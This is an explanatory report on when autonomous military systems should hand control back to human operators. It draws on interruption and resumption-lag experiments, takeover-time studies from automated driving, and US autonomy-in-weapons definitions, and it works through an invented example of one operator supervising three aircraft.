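# Timing Control Handoffs in Military Autonomy Around Workload Peaks and Mission Events

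## Control handoffs and why their timing matters

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and air defence systems that can do much of their work without a person at the controls. People still supervise these machines and sometimes take over parts of the work. A handoff is a transfer of control over a task between a person and an automated system, in either direction. For example, a pilot hands off control by switching on an autopilot. When the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can do and returns control to the pilot, the transfer is called a handback.

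Taking a task back from a machine is usually harder than handing it over. An operator handing over a task can choose the moment and knows the task's status, but one taking it back may be busy with something else and has to find out what the machine has been doing. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study of control transfers in a simulated cockpit, states that transitions rearrange a person's attention and awareness, "often at the very moment when performance is most fragile". It separates voluntary handoffs, which the operator starts or confirms, from forced ones, which the system carries out on its own.

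The problem grows as one person controls more machines. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, expected that soldiers would sometimes control uncrewed vehicles on the move and under fire. They already had reason to worry because, in early simulations, ordinary duties such as radio traffic and local security severely limited a soldier's ability to supervise even one vehicle. Some manufacturers now sell drones in teams for a single operator.

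### Workload, awareness and time

Workload is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. A workload peak is a short period when that demand is near or above capacity. Badly designed automation can create these peaks. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener called such automation "clumsy" in 1988. Parasuraman and colleagues give the standard example, in which air traffic control changes an airliner's runway during the last minutes of descent and the crew must reprogram the flight computer when they have the least attention to spare.

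Too little work also causes problems, because people with nothing to do get bored and stop watching closely. An operator who looks free may therefore be slow to understand a sudden request. A quiet moment is still a better time to ask than a workload peak, but it does not guarantee a good answer.

Much of what the operator lacks at a handback is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what is likely to happen next. Suppose a drone is following a truck. The operator perceives that the truck has stopped, comprehends that it has stopped at a checkpoint, and projects that it will soon turn off the road and out of the camera's view. An operator who has not been following the truck may see it on the screen at once but still need time for the other two levels. That operator can therefore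 press a button to accept control well before being ready to use it.

The time budget runs from the system's request that the operator take control to when the operator must be in control. The takeover time runs from the same request to the operator's first effective control action. If a system sends a request at second 10 and the operator must be in control at second 50, the budget is 40 seconds, and the handback works only if the takeover time is shorter than that. Designers can lengthen the budget by having the system send the request earlier, but they have less influence over the takeover time, which depends on the person, the task and what else is going on.

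Adaptive automation takes over or returns tasks during operation, in response to events or to the operator's state. Vogl and colleagues describe a loop in which the system monitors signals such as heart rate, eye movements and task demands, uses them to estimate the operator's workload, and switches automation on or off to bring workload back into a middle range. Parasuraman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which military air traffic controllers used a computer aid that calculated descent paths. The aid was the same in every condition, but its timing affected workload. Pupil and heart measurements showed lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it stayed on throughout or came on only in light traffic.

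That result concerns a machine that takes work away from a busy person, whereas an autonomous vehicle adds work when it runs into difficulty. Researchers also disagree about who should decide on the transfers. The machine decides in adaptive systems, and the operator decides in adaptable ones. Critics of adaptive systems, including the researchers Charles Billings and David Woods, warned that operators may be unable to predict what these systems will do next. Leaving the choice to the operator removes much of that uncertainty but gives a busy person one more thing to decide.

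### Approving an action and supervising it

A person "in the loop" must approve each action before the system takes it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system act and may intervene to stop it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) formally defines categories that roughly match these terms. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further input, but its operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

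With a person in the loop, the system waits for an answer, and a delay may lose the opportunity to act. With a person on the loop, the system carries on unless the operator intervenes, and a late intervention may come after the harm. A weapon is therefore supervised, whatever its label, only if the operator can stop a mistaken engagement in time.

The directive's approval rules favour supervision when time is short. Most autonomous weapon systems need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which many weapons arrive at once, are exempt if they engage objects and not people, probably because nobody could approve each shot quickly enough. Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar allowance for adaptive automation in general. They wanted early systems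 to ask permission before taking over a task, or to announce that they would take over unless overridden, but accepted that systems could act immediately without the crew's permission for safety and crew protection.

Systems do not always stay in one category. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each engagement. The same drone can therefore put quite different demands on its operator's time, depending on the rules a unit flies it under.

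These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No replacement was public by early December, so the January 2023 definitions are the latest available.

### What a handoff transfers

A handoff can transfer a decision, control of a vehicle or sensor, or the authority to use force. One request may involve all three, but they place different demands on the operator and can be delayed for different lengths of time.

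The decision handed to an operator can be small. In a simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues used, one person identified targets from a drone's camera, answered radio messages and supervised a ground robot that stopped at obstacles and asked for help. If the robot could cross the obstacle, the operator only had to tell it to continue. If the obstacle blocked the way, the operator had to plan a new route, which took much more thought. The main questions for a decision are how much the operator must understand before answering and how long the answer stays useful. A stopped robot can often wait, and an operator can often fit a short answer between two other tasks.

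Controlling a vehicle or sensor is continuous work that keeps the operator's hands on the controls and eyes on the right display. Handing that work back to the operator is hard to fit around an engagement because the operator cannot finish it with one reply. Delay also has physical consequences, since a fast aircraft keeps moving while its operator works out where it is heading, whereas a hovering one can hold its place for as long as its battery lasts.

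Authority to use force is separate from physical control of a weapon. An operator who has nothing to steer must still judge whether an attack is lawful and fits the commander's intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy asks for human judgement about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but does not require anyone to operate it by hand. The American THAAD missile defence system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, divides the work in roughly this way. Its computers do most of the sensing, analysis and choice of response, and a person controls the execution. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their own flight paths after losing the radio link, so control of the aircraft could pass to the machine without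 the choice of target.

Authority can also go out of date. Just Security gives the case of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation, but it is unclear whether that selection still covers single tanks that have left it. If it does not, the swarm needs a new human decision on arrival, when the tanks are escaping and the brigade's staff are probably busy with the rest of the attack. Requesting the decision during the approach would give the staff more time, but they would have to judge a scene that the drones had not yet observed.

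### Why requests tend to come at bad moments

An autonomous system typically needs help when it detects a contact it cannot identify, loses a sensor, or reaches the edge of the area where it has permission to operate. Under US policy, a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. The Department of Defense does not specify how early the system should request input or what it should do if the operator is occupied.

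Operators are likely to be busy when a machine needs help, because the events that defeat the machine often add to its operator's workload as well. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, decoys, degraded communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. An enemy who jams a drone's navigation has probably begun to attack, and the same attack fills the operator's radio and screens. This argument rests on how combat works, and experiments add little on how often such overlaps happen. In the simulation with the ground robot, the researchers designed the mission so that requests arrived among other duties, so the results can show how the overlap affects people but not how common it is in the field.

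The three triggers also differ in how much warning they give. Software can predict from speed and heading when an aircraft will reach a boundary, often minutes ahead. A contact may gradually become less clear, which gives some notice. A sensor can fail without warning. Designers have a real choice about when a handoff happens only if the need for it can be predicted. For sudden failures, they can do little except prepare for a handoff at a bad moment.

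Better autonomy reduces the number of requests for human help, but it does not settle how to handle the requests that remain, and reliable automation can make errors more harmful. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing battlefield targets in which a computer gave advice that was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced the accuracy of people's choices, and the damage was greater with the more reliable aid, presumably because people had stopped checking it. Wrong advice did no such harm when the computer supplied information and left the ranking of options to the person. The experiment did not test interrupted operators, but it gives reason to fear that someone who receives a recommendation in the middle of another task will approve it without much thought. In air defence, where Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft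 in 2003, that kind of approval can kill people on one's own side.

### An example: one operator and three aircraft

This example and its numbers are invented. One operator supervises three unarmed uncrewed aircraft with cameras. The operator is also responsible for a separate weapon and is about to conduct an engagement with it. Aircraft 2 is following a vehicle towards the edge of its authorised area. At 0 seconds, its software predicts that the aircraft will reach the edge at 180 seconds. By then the operator must be in control of the aircraft and must decide whether to seek permission to go further or let the vehicle go.

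| Time (invented) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The software of aircraft 2 predicts that it will need the operator |
| 60 seconds | The operator's own engagement begins |
| 130 seconds | The engagement ends |
| 180 seconds | The operator must be in control of aircraft 2 |

The handback involves a decision and the control of an aircraft. The operator keeps the authority to use force in the other engagement throughout, and a badly timed request could disrupt that task. There are 60 seconds before the engagement and 50 seconds after it. A request at 0 seconds gives the operator the most time, but it arrives while they are preparing to fire, and the vehicle may turn away before the aircraft reaches the boundary. A request at 130 seconds avoids the engagement but leaves 50 seconds for an operator whose attention has been elsewhere.

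Choosing when to hand over control takes several steps. The designer first needs to know how much harm a badly timed request does, which interruption experiments have measured, and how much notice an operator needs. The next steps are to mark the parts of the mission in which control should not change hands and to estimate the operator's workload as the mission unfolds. With that information, the system can make the request now, wait, or act alone. The request needs a suitable warning, a form of consent and a display, and the designer needs a plan for requests that cannot wait. Finally, the designer needs to judge how far the evidence supports each of these choices.

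## Finding out what a badly timed request costs

An operator needs time to deal with a request for help, and then more time to get back to the task it interrupted. Designers can easily overlook this second delay because it comes after the operator has answered, when the handback looks complete. Its length depends heavily on when the request arrives. Psychologists have studied this delay since at least the early 1980s by making people leave one task for another before finishing the first.

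### Leaving a task and coming back to it

The most common explanation of why badly timed requests hurt performance comes from *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). In this account, a goal is an intention, such as checking the altitude of a particular aircraft, and goals are ordinary memories that fade and compete with one another. Each goal has a level of activation, roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does.

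When a request arrives, the operator has to spend a second or two of attention forming a new goal and making it more active than the goals already in memory. The old goal begins to fade once the operator stops attending to it. Altmann and Trafton's simplified equation for a goal's activation is m = ln(n/√T), where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the goal's age. Someone who has brought a goal to mind twice as often can therefore leave it four times as long before it fades to the same level. The equation also implies that a goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

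Other goals also remain in memory, including ones the person has already dealt with. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. If the interrupted goal has dropped below that level, the person is more likely to retrieve some other goal, and may then repeat or skip a step. A goal strengthened too much will come to mind later, when it is no longer wanted, so concentrating very hard on every goal does not solve the problem.

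To return to an interrupted task, a person usually needs a cue, such as a highlighted contact on a radar screen. The cue has to be present before they leave, so that they can associate it with the goal, and again when they come back. The few seconds between an alert and the interruption are therefore useful. Someone whose phone rings during a conversation can use the ringing to finish a sentence or agree when to carry on. Altmann and Trafton suggested that operators could learn to respond to an alert by picking out a cue for the task they were about to leave.

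The resumption lag is the time a person takes to restart a task after an interruption. Altmann and Trafton made predictions about interruptions but did not measure this lag. They tested their theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and must keep setting one goal aside to pursue another. Hodgetts and Jones later interrupted people solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. Longer interruptions increased the time people took to resume their goal, and complex interruptions increased it further.

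The time lost to a badly timed request is different from the switch cost that psychologists measure in task-switching experiments. In those experiments a person alternates between two quick tasks, such as judging whether a number is odd and then whether it is large. The first answer after a change of task is slower, usually by a fraction of a second. But the person finishes each judgement before starting the next, so they never have to remember where they left off. Hodgetts and Jones concluded that switching costs could not simply account for their results. In the experiments described below, people typically took between two and seven seconds to make their first move on the interrupted task, so a designer who allowed only for the switch cost would underestimate the delay by a factor of ten or more.

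### Interrupting people during and between desk tasks

If a request disrupts people because it leaves a goal unfinished, one that arrives between two tasks should disrupt them much less than one that arrives during a task. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested this with 50 people at a desktop computer. Each person worked through 18 tasks of six kinds, lasting about 30 seconds each, and was interrupted by 12 side tasks of about 20 seconds each, either choosing a headline for a news item or deciding whether to trade a share. For half the participants, the side task covered the screen about halfway through a main task. The other half got the same side tasks just after finishing one main task and before starting the next, so only the timing differed between the groups.

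| Main task | Time without interruption (seconds) | Time with interruption (seconds) | Extra time | Extra annoyance compared with the group interrupted between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | 31.5 | 39.1 | 24% | 68% |
| Counting a repeated word | 15.3 | 19.3 | 27% | 106% |
| Reading a passage | 45.9 | 49.3 | 7% | 31% |
| Reading a tournament chart | 34.7 | 38.3 | 10% | 41% |
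| Ticking matching words | 16.2 | 18.9 | 16% | 50% |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 | 32.4 | 3% | 40% |

The times exclude the side task, so the extra seconds are purely time spent getting going again. Bailey and Konstan thought that harder tasks suffered more, but the pattern is loose, since participants ranked reading as the second hardest task and it took only 7% longer. Memory for goals offers another possible explanation. Adding lost the most time, nearly eight seconds, and it requires people to keep a running total in their heads. Form-filling lost about one second, and a half-completed form shows where the person stopped.

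The 3% to 27% range comes from comparing interrupted tasks with uninterrupted ones only within the group that was interrupted mid-task. In the group that received side tasks at the boundaries, the side tasks did not slow the main tasks. The two groups' overall times did not differ reliably, probably because some people are much faster than others.

People who received side tasks in the middle of their work made about twice as many errors as the others, roughly two per ten tasks instead of one. Yet they made no more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan attribute this to people holding back some attention for the next interruption, although they also suggest that the effects of an interruption may linger into later tasks. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, an operator who expects a request from an aircraft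 at any moment may work less accurately even when none comes.

People also completed the side tasks about 15% faster when interrupted mid-task, although that difference was only marginally significant. Bailey and Konstan concluded that people can start a new task much more easily than they can resume an old one. A prompt answer to a request is therefore poor evidence that the request came at a good time. Participants' anxiety rose about twice as much over the session when the side tasks arrived mid-task, by 11.7 points compared with 6.3 on a scale from 20 to 80.

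Almost any job contains many boundaries, from the end of a keystroke to the end of the whole job. Iqbal and Bailey, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), asked at which ones a system should interrupt. They used recordings of pupil size, which increases slightly with mental effort, to find the points of lowest and highest workload in three computer tasks. Twelve people then did the tasks while an experimenter, watching their screens remotely, interrupted them at the best (lowest-workload), worst (highest-workload) or random points, or not at all. In the document-editing task, the best point was after the last correction and before opening the menu to save the file, and the worst was between placing the cursor and typing.

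People took 2.1 seconds to resume their task when interrupted at the best point, 5.7 seconds at a random point and 6.7 seconds at the worst point. The difference between the random and worst points was not statistically significant, so a system that sends requests whenever it needs help may disrupt people about as much as one that picks the worst moments. The best moment was usually only a few seconds away from the others, so a short delay was enough to avoid most of the disruption. The study had 12 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the differences in annoyance between the best points and the other two were only marginally significant.

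To study why boundaries help, Bailey and Iqbal (2008), in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, measured pupil size as a sign of workload in 24 people who planned a route, edited a document or sorted email. Workload fell mainly at boundaries that ended a large piece of work. Averaged over every boundary in the route-planning task, the fall was close to zero, because workload did not fall at the smallest ones, such as the one between finding a number and memorising it. Even at the larger boundaries, pupils stayed well above their resting size. Boundaries lasted about half a second on average, and about a second after the largest pieces of work, so software that looks for them in real time would have to act almost at once or predict them.

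These data overlap with the pupil records behind the 2005 experiment, so the two studies do not provide independent support. *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) does provide independent support. In this master's thesis, undergraduates planned a trip by choosing a rental car, an itinerary and a restaurant. They took longer to resume the task, and reported more workload and frustration, when they were interrupted between small steps. Interruptions between large steps had about the same effect as no interruption. Results were the same for one interruption as for three, which suggests that timing matters more than count at these low numbers.

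Some experiments have found that interruptions can help. Bailey and Konstan cite Zijlstra and colleagues (1999), who found that people edited documents faster when interrupted, perhaps because they could set their own pace and the interruptions roused them. They also cite Speier and colleagues (1999), who found that interruptions improved decisions when workload was low and harmed them when it was high. Both results fit the earlier point that an operator with too little to do also has problems, so it would be unwise to assume that every request is harmful.

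People seem to put off interruptions until task boundaries without being told to. In *Multitasking and monotasking* (2010), Salvucci and Bogunovich gave people an email task and occasionally sent them chat messages, which they could answer when they liked. The messages arrived equally often at points of high and low workload, but people switched to the chat at low-workload points 94% of the time. Operators who are allowed to put off a request will therefore probably choose a reasonable moment to answer it, provided that the task has such moments and nothing forces them to answer sooner. They then have to remember that the request is waiting, which is a burden in itself.

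### When the task moves on during the interruption

Unlike a half-edited document, a radar picture keeps changing while its operator is interrupted. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, explain that this matters for the theory because an accurate memory of a scene that has changed may be useless, in which case the person has to look around and rebuild their understanding. To see whether people rely on memory or on rebuilding, they asked 110 people to follow five moving dots among seven others. The dots then vanished for 5, 15 or 30 seconds but kept moving out of sight while the participants checked sums. Afterwards the participants had to pick out the original five.

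People with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind despite distraction, chose more accurately after interruptions of every length. People who were better at searching a cluttered picture resumed faster, but only after the 15- and 30-second interruptions. The study compares individuals, so it cannot prove which mental processes they used, but it suggests that people use memory after any interruption and depend more on rebuilding the picture after longer ones. This affects what a cue should show. A marker on the contact the operator was examining helps them recover the goal, but it shows little of what the other contacts have done since.

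*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) used a task much closer to military work. Sixty-two students played a warship's tactical coordinator in a simplified version of air defence aboard Canadian frigates. In each four-minute scenario 27 aircraft appeared, with up to ten on the screen at once, and eight of them would hit the ship unless the student identified and destroyed them. In half the scenarios the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the student answered three yes-or-no questions, as if a higher headquarters had asked for information. The researchers made sure that no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds before or after it, so any harm came from the break in concentration or the lost working time, not from missing a new threat.

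Students with the basic display made their first click about 2.1 seconds after the screen came back, but they made decisions about each aircraft more slowly for the next 20 seconds. Their eye movements took 40 to 60 seconds after the interruption to return to normal. Hostile aircraft also got closer to the ship before the students destroyed them in the interrupted scenarios. Part of this effect may come from the 24 seconds in which they could not work, because students in the uninterrupted scenarios could use that time to classify aircraft already on the screen.

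Decision times averaged over the whole four minutes were the same with and without an interruption, and students did not rate interrupted scenarios as more mentally demanding. Iqbal and Bailey had also found no effect of timing on rated workload, although Powers did find one. Relying on mission averages and questionnaires in a trial could easily lead evaluators to conclude that a badly timed request was harmless.

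Hodgetts and colleagues also gave some of the students an additional display, either a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship or a table that logged every change. Both had helped people keep track of the situation in earlier work without interruptions. Here they slowed recovery, with first clicks after about 3.0 seconds for the timeline and 2.6 for the table. These students tended to look first at the centre of the radar, whereas those with the basic display looked around the edges. The researchers suspected the extra information had narrowed the students' attention.

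An interruption may have longer effects in other tasks. In *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions*, Loft, Sadler and colleagues (2015) had people monitor contacts on a simulated submarine display, notice heading changes and decide when to engage an enemy. A 20-second blank screen with a small sorting task interrupted them. The researchers kept the scene almost identical before and after, so there was very little to catch up on, but participants still had worse situation awareness when they returned. They were slower to make correct engagement decisions, and slower and less accurate in noticing heading changes, although these tasks arose at least 40 seconds after the interruption ended. Loft and colleagues think people had to work out again where the contacts were relative to one another, because they had either forgotten the layout or never properly taken it in.

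A fading goal alone does not easily explain that result, since 40 seconds is ample time to remember the task. The result suggests that people lost the overall picture, and it makes the first click a poor measure of recovery. A more recent air traffic control simulation, in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (2024), also found that answering a telephone reduced situation awareness.

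Other air traffic control experiments, on tasks that people have to remember to do later, have had mixed results. An operator who sees a request but plans to finish something else first has to remember in the same way. In *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control* (2018), Wilson, Farrell, Visser and Loft asked participants to remember to resolve a future conflict between two aircraft, and to treat one aircraft differently when passing it on to the next sector. An interruption with a blank screen made them slower to return to the conflict, and a demanding memory test in place of the blank screen did not slow them any further. When the interruption consisted of running a second sector, however, they were more likely to forget the conflict altogether. None of the interruptions affected how well they followed the instruction about passing on an aircraft.

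People seem to confuse or forget what they meant to do when an interrupting task resembles the current one. This is relevant to anyone supervising several drones, because a request from one aircraft brings maps, symbols and decisions similar to those the operator is already handling for another. A request that differs more from the current task might do less harm, although the experiment did not test drones.

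A year later, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) examined the kind of instruction that interruption had not affected more thoroughly in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*. In 32 trials each, 78 students were told to press a different key when a particular aircraft left their sector, which happened 37 to 117 seconds later. In half the trials, they spent 27 seconds of that time managing another sector. The interruption again made no difference to how fast or accurately they carried out the instruction. The aircraft stayed on the display and flashed when it was time to act, so the students probably had to rely much less on memory.

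Students forgot the instruction more often as the delay grew. While holding it in mind, they were also slower at routine work and less accurate at spotting aircraft on a collision course. So if an operator puts off a request, remembering it can use up attention that the delay was supposed to protect. A system can relieve some of that burden by storing the request and presenting it again at a suitable moment.

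### From a side task to a transfer of control

All these experiments interrupted people briefly with something small, whether a news headline, a few sums or half a minute in another sector, and then let them return to their main task. A handback gives the operator a vehicle to control, possibly for the rest of the mission, so the interruption may have no clear end. The transfer itself can also add workload. A badly timed handback is therefore probably more disruptive than the interruptions in these experiments, but the studies don't show by how much.

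The studies mostly measured damage to the task that people left, and provide little evidence of how well people handled the request. Bailey and Konstan did not score their side tasks because these had no right answers. Their participants appeared to hurry back to the task they had left. An operator who does the same may be more likely to make a wrong decision about a drone's route, which could matter more than a few lost seconds on the other task.

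Neither group of experiments tested whether waiting for a boundary helps when the task keeps changing. The desk studies compared good and bad moments to interrupt, but used static tasks. The naval, submarine and air traffic experiments used changing tasks, but compared an interruption with no interruption. An operator watching ten aircraft reaches a boundary after classifying one of them, while the other nine carry on. Waiting for that boundary should protect the operator's current goal, but there is less reason to expect it to protect their awareness of the other nine. The safest boundaries in such work are probably larger ones, such as the end of an engagement.

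Most participants were students with no more than a few hours' practice. Wilson told PsyPost's *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory* that expert controllers would be far less likely to forget deferred tasks as often as the participants did, and hoped to repeat the work with real controllers. Trained military operators may also be less affected by interruptions. However, the naval experiment deliberately kept new threats away from the interruption, which a real enemy would not do.

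For these reasons, a designer should use the published numbers as a guide to what to measure with the people who will use the system. The basic trial would send the same handback request during a task and at the end of one and, for comparison, include a period with no request. The naval and submarine results suggest timing every decision in at least the first minute after the operator returns, and grouping the times into blocks of about 20 seconds, because an average over the mission can hide the effect. Bailey and Konstan's results support counting errors throughout the session, including on tasks that no request interrupted. The trial should also score what the operator did with the aircraft.

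In the invented example, the operator's own engagement runs from 60 to 130 seconds, and the operator must be in control of aircraft 2 at 180 seconds. Suppose the system sends its request at 90 seconds, and the operator acknowledges it and returns to the engagement, intending to take the aircraft afterwards. Suppose also that a simulator trial found the following adverse effects, which are invented too.

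| Effect of a request at 90 seconds (invented) | Added time |
|---|---|
| Reading and acknowledging the request | 12 seconds |
| Restarting the engagement | 5 seconds |
| Slower decisions just after restarting | 4 seconds |
| Total | 21 seconds |

If the target allows the delay, the engagement now ends at 151 seconds instead of 130. The operator then has 29 seconds to take control of aircraft 2, compared with 50 if the system had waited until the engagement was over to make the request. The earlier request has also disturbed the engagement.

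A request at 0 seconds does not interrupt the engagement, but if the operator puts it off until the engagement ends, they must remember it for 130 seconds while preparing to fire and then firing. That is slightly longer than the longest delay in the 2019 air traffic experiment, in which students forgot more often as the delay grew. If the system holds the request until 130 seconds, the operator has nothing to remember and the request takes no time from the engagement, but the time budget is much shorter.

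## Working out how much notice the operator needs

If the system holds its request until the operator's engagement ends, 50 seconds remain before someone must be in control of aircraft 2. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the operator responds and how long they need to understand what the aircraft and the vehicle are doing.

Most measurements of these times come from research on cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. Researchers agree that takeover time starts with the request, but disagree about when it ends. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pushing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang,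 Calvert and van Lint (2026) chose the deliberate input. They noted that the time people take to get their hands ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex.

Drivers can make even a deliberate input before they know what is going on. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness, according to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020). A typical driver may therefore steer for about four seconds without a full picture of the traffic.

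### The latest safe request time

The latest safe request time is the last moment at which a request still leaves the operator enough time to take control properly. A designer finds it by working backwards from the moment when the operator must be in control:

**latest safe request time = moment of need − allowance for a slow response − time to regain situation awareness**

The predicted moment of need can be wrong. An aircraft following a vehicle will reach the aircraft's boundary sooner if the vehicle speeds up, so the designer should use the earliest plausible moment. If the operator must then do something slow, such as turning the aircraft round, the moment of need has to be earlier by the time that manoeuvre takes.

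Response and understanding overlap, because an operator starts looking at the map while reaching for the controls. Subtracting both allowances assumes one follows the other, so the formula errs towards more notice. A designer who wants to shorten the notice should measure the overlap. The driving simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared people who drove throughout with people who took over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. By this method, the minimum notice is the shortest that makes drivers returning from automation as aware as those who drove throughout. A military trial could compare operators who take over a drone with operators who have flown it from the start.

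Driving researchers use a similar sum. Liang and colleagues define a sufficient time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a "takeover buffer", the time left once the driver has regained control. The buffer covers the manoeuvre and some spare time so that the driver doesn't feel rushed.

### Why the average response is too short an allowance

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 takeover times, each an average (or an estimate of it from the median) for one group of people in one test condition. The times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most are short, with a long tail of slow ones, and individual response times tend to be skewed the same way. The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

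Time pressure hides much of this spread. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers under no time pressure, who were either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Claims Journal (2017) reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argued that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

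A hypothetical trial shows how much difference this makes. Suppose trained operators take 13 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 9 seconds, and their response times follow a log-normal distribution. This lopsided distribution fitted Zhang and colleagues' averages better than the symmetrical bell curve did.

| Allowance for the response (invented) | Responses that would come too late |
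|---|---|
| 10.7 seconds (the median) | 50% |
| 13 seconds (the average) | 38% |
| 30 seconds | 5% |
| 46 seconds | 1% |

Notice equal to the average response time would be too short more than a third of the time. Cutting late responses from 5% to 1% takes another 16 seconds of notice, so the right allowance depends on how much harm a late response would do. The system also needs a fallback behaviour because no allowance covers an operator who never answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly warned against using their averages for drivers to set a safe time budget, since crash risk depends on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

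In their data, the average and the spread of takeover times also rise together, with a correlation of 0.82 (a perfect match would be 1). Conditions that slow people down on average therefore tend to slow the slowest people even more. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, and probably more for the slowest people. A designer who measures response times with idle operators and adds a few seconds for a busy one is likely to allow too little time.

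Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster than they might be on the road. The averages usually excluded drivers who never responded. Drivers also responded about one second faster on their second takeover, and most of the studies tested each driver repeatedly. An operator whose drone rarely requests help may respond more like a driver facing a first takeover.

### What driving studies recommend

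The recommended time budgets in Liang and colleagues' review run from 5 to 15 seconds. Five of the studies they list show how little of that time drivers spend on the response itself:

| Speed (km/h) | Budgets tested (seconds) | Average takeover time at each budget (seconds) | Recommended budget (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | at least 7 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
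| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | at least 8 |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds across the studies that allowed the calculation. Drivers thus needed more than twice as long after responding as they took to respond. They may need even longer, because in six of the nine listed studies that compared several budgets, the researchers recommended the longest one they had tried and so may have stopped before finding the best.

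The same team tested the buffer directly in a simulator. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, gave 57 drivers 7 seconds' warning of a collision ahead on a motorway, at 100 km/h. Each driver took control nine times, in empty, moderate or denser traffic and while doing an easy, medium or hard memory task. Buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds were best for both safety and comfort. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder and want more time. Harder memory tasks brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but did not significantly change how much time they said they wanted. Asking operators how much notice they want may therefore miss the effect of a demanding task.

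More notice is not always better. Liang and colleagues describe takeover quality as rising with notice, levelling off and then slowly falling, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They based this curve on the literature and have not yet fitted it to data. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues' review counts 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, braking sharply can keep a driver further from a hazard but make the takeover feel worse.

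People also take longer to respond when they have more time. In the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers with a long time budget took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers with a short one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who have time to wait check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. So a designer cannot assume that response times measured with a 10-second warning will stay the same with a one-minute warning. The trial should use the notice that the real system will give.

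### Why these figures may not suit weapon operators

An operator supervising several aircraft may need more notice than a driver, who sits inside the vehicle, faces the road and resumes a task done every day. The operator has to work out which aircraft is handing back control, what it was doing and what the rules allow, often from a map and a narrow camera picture. A driver can put down a newspaper immediately, and in the 2025 experiment Liang and colleagues told participants to abandon the memory task at once, but an operator in the middle of an engagement may be unable to stop. The handback may also call for a judgement about permission or the use of force, which takes longer than steering or braking.

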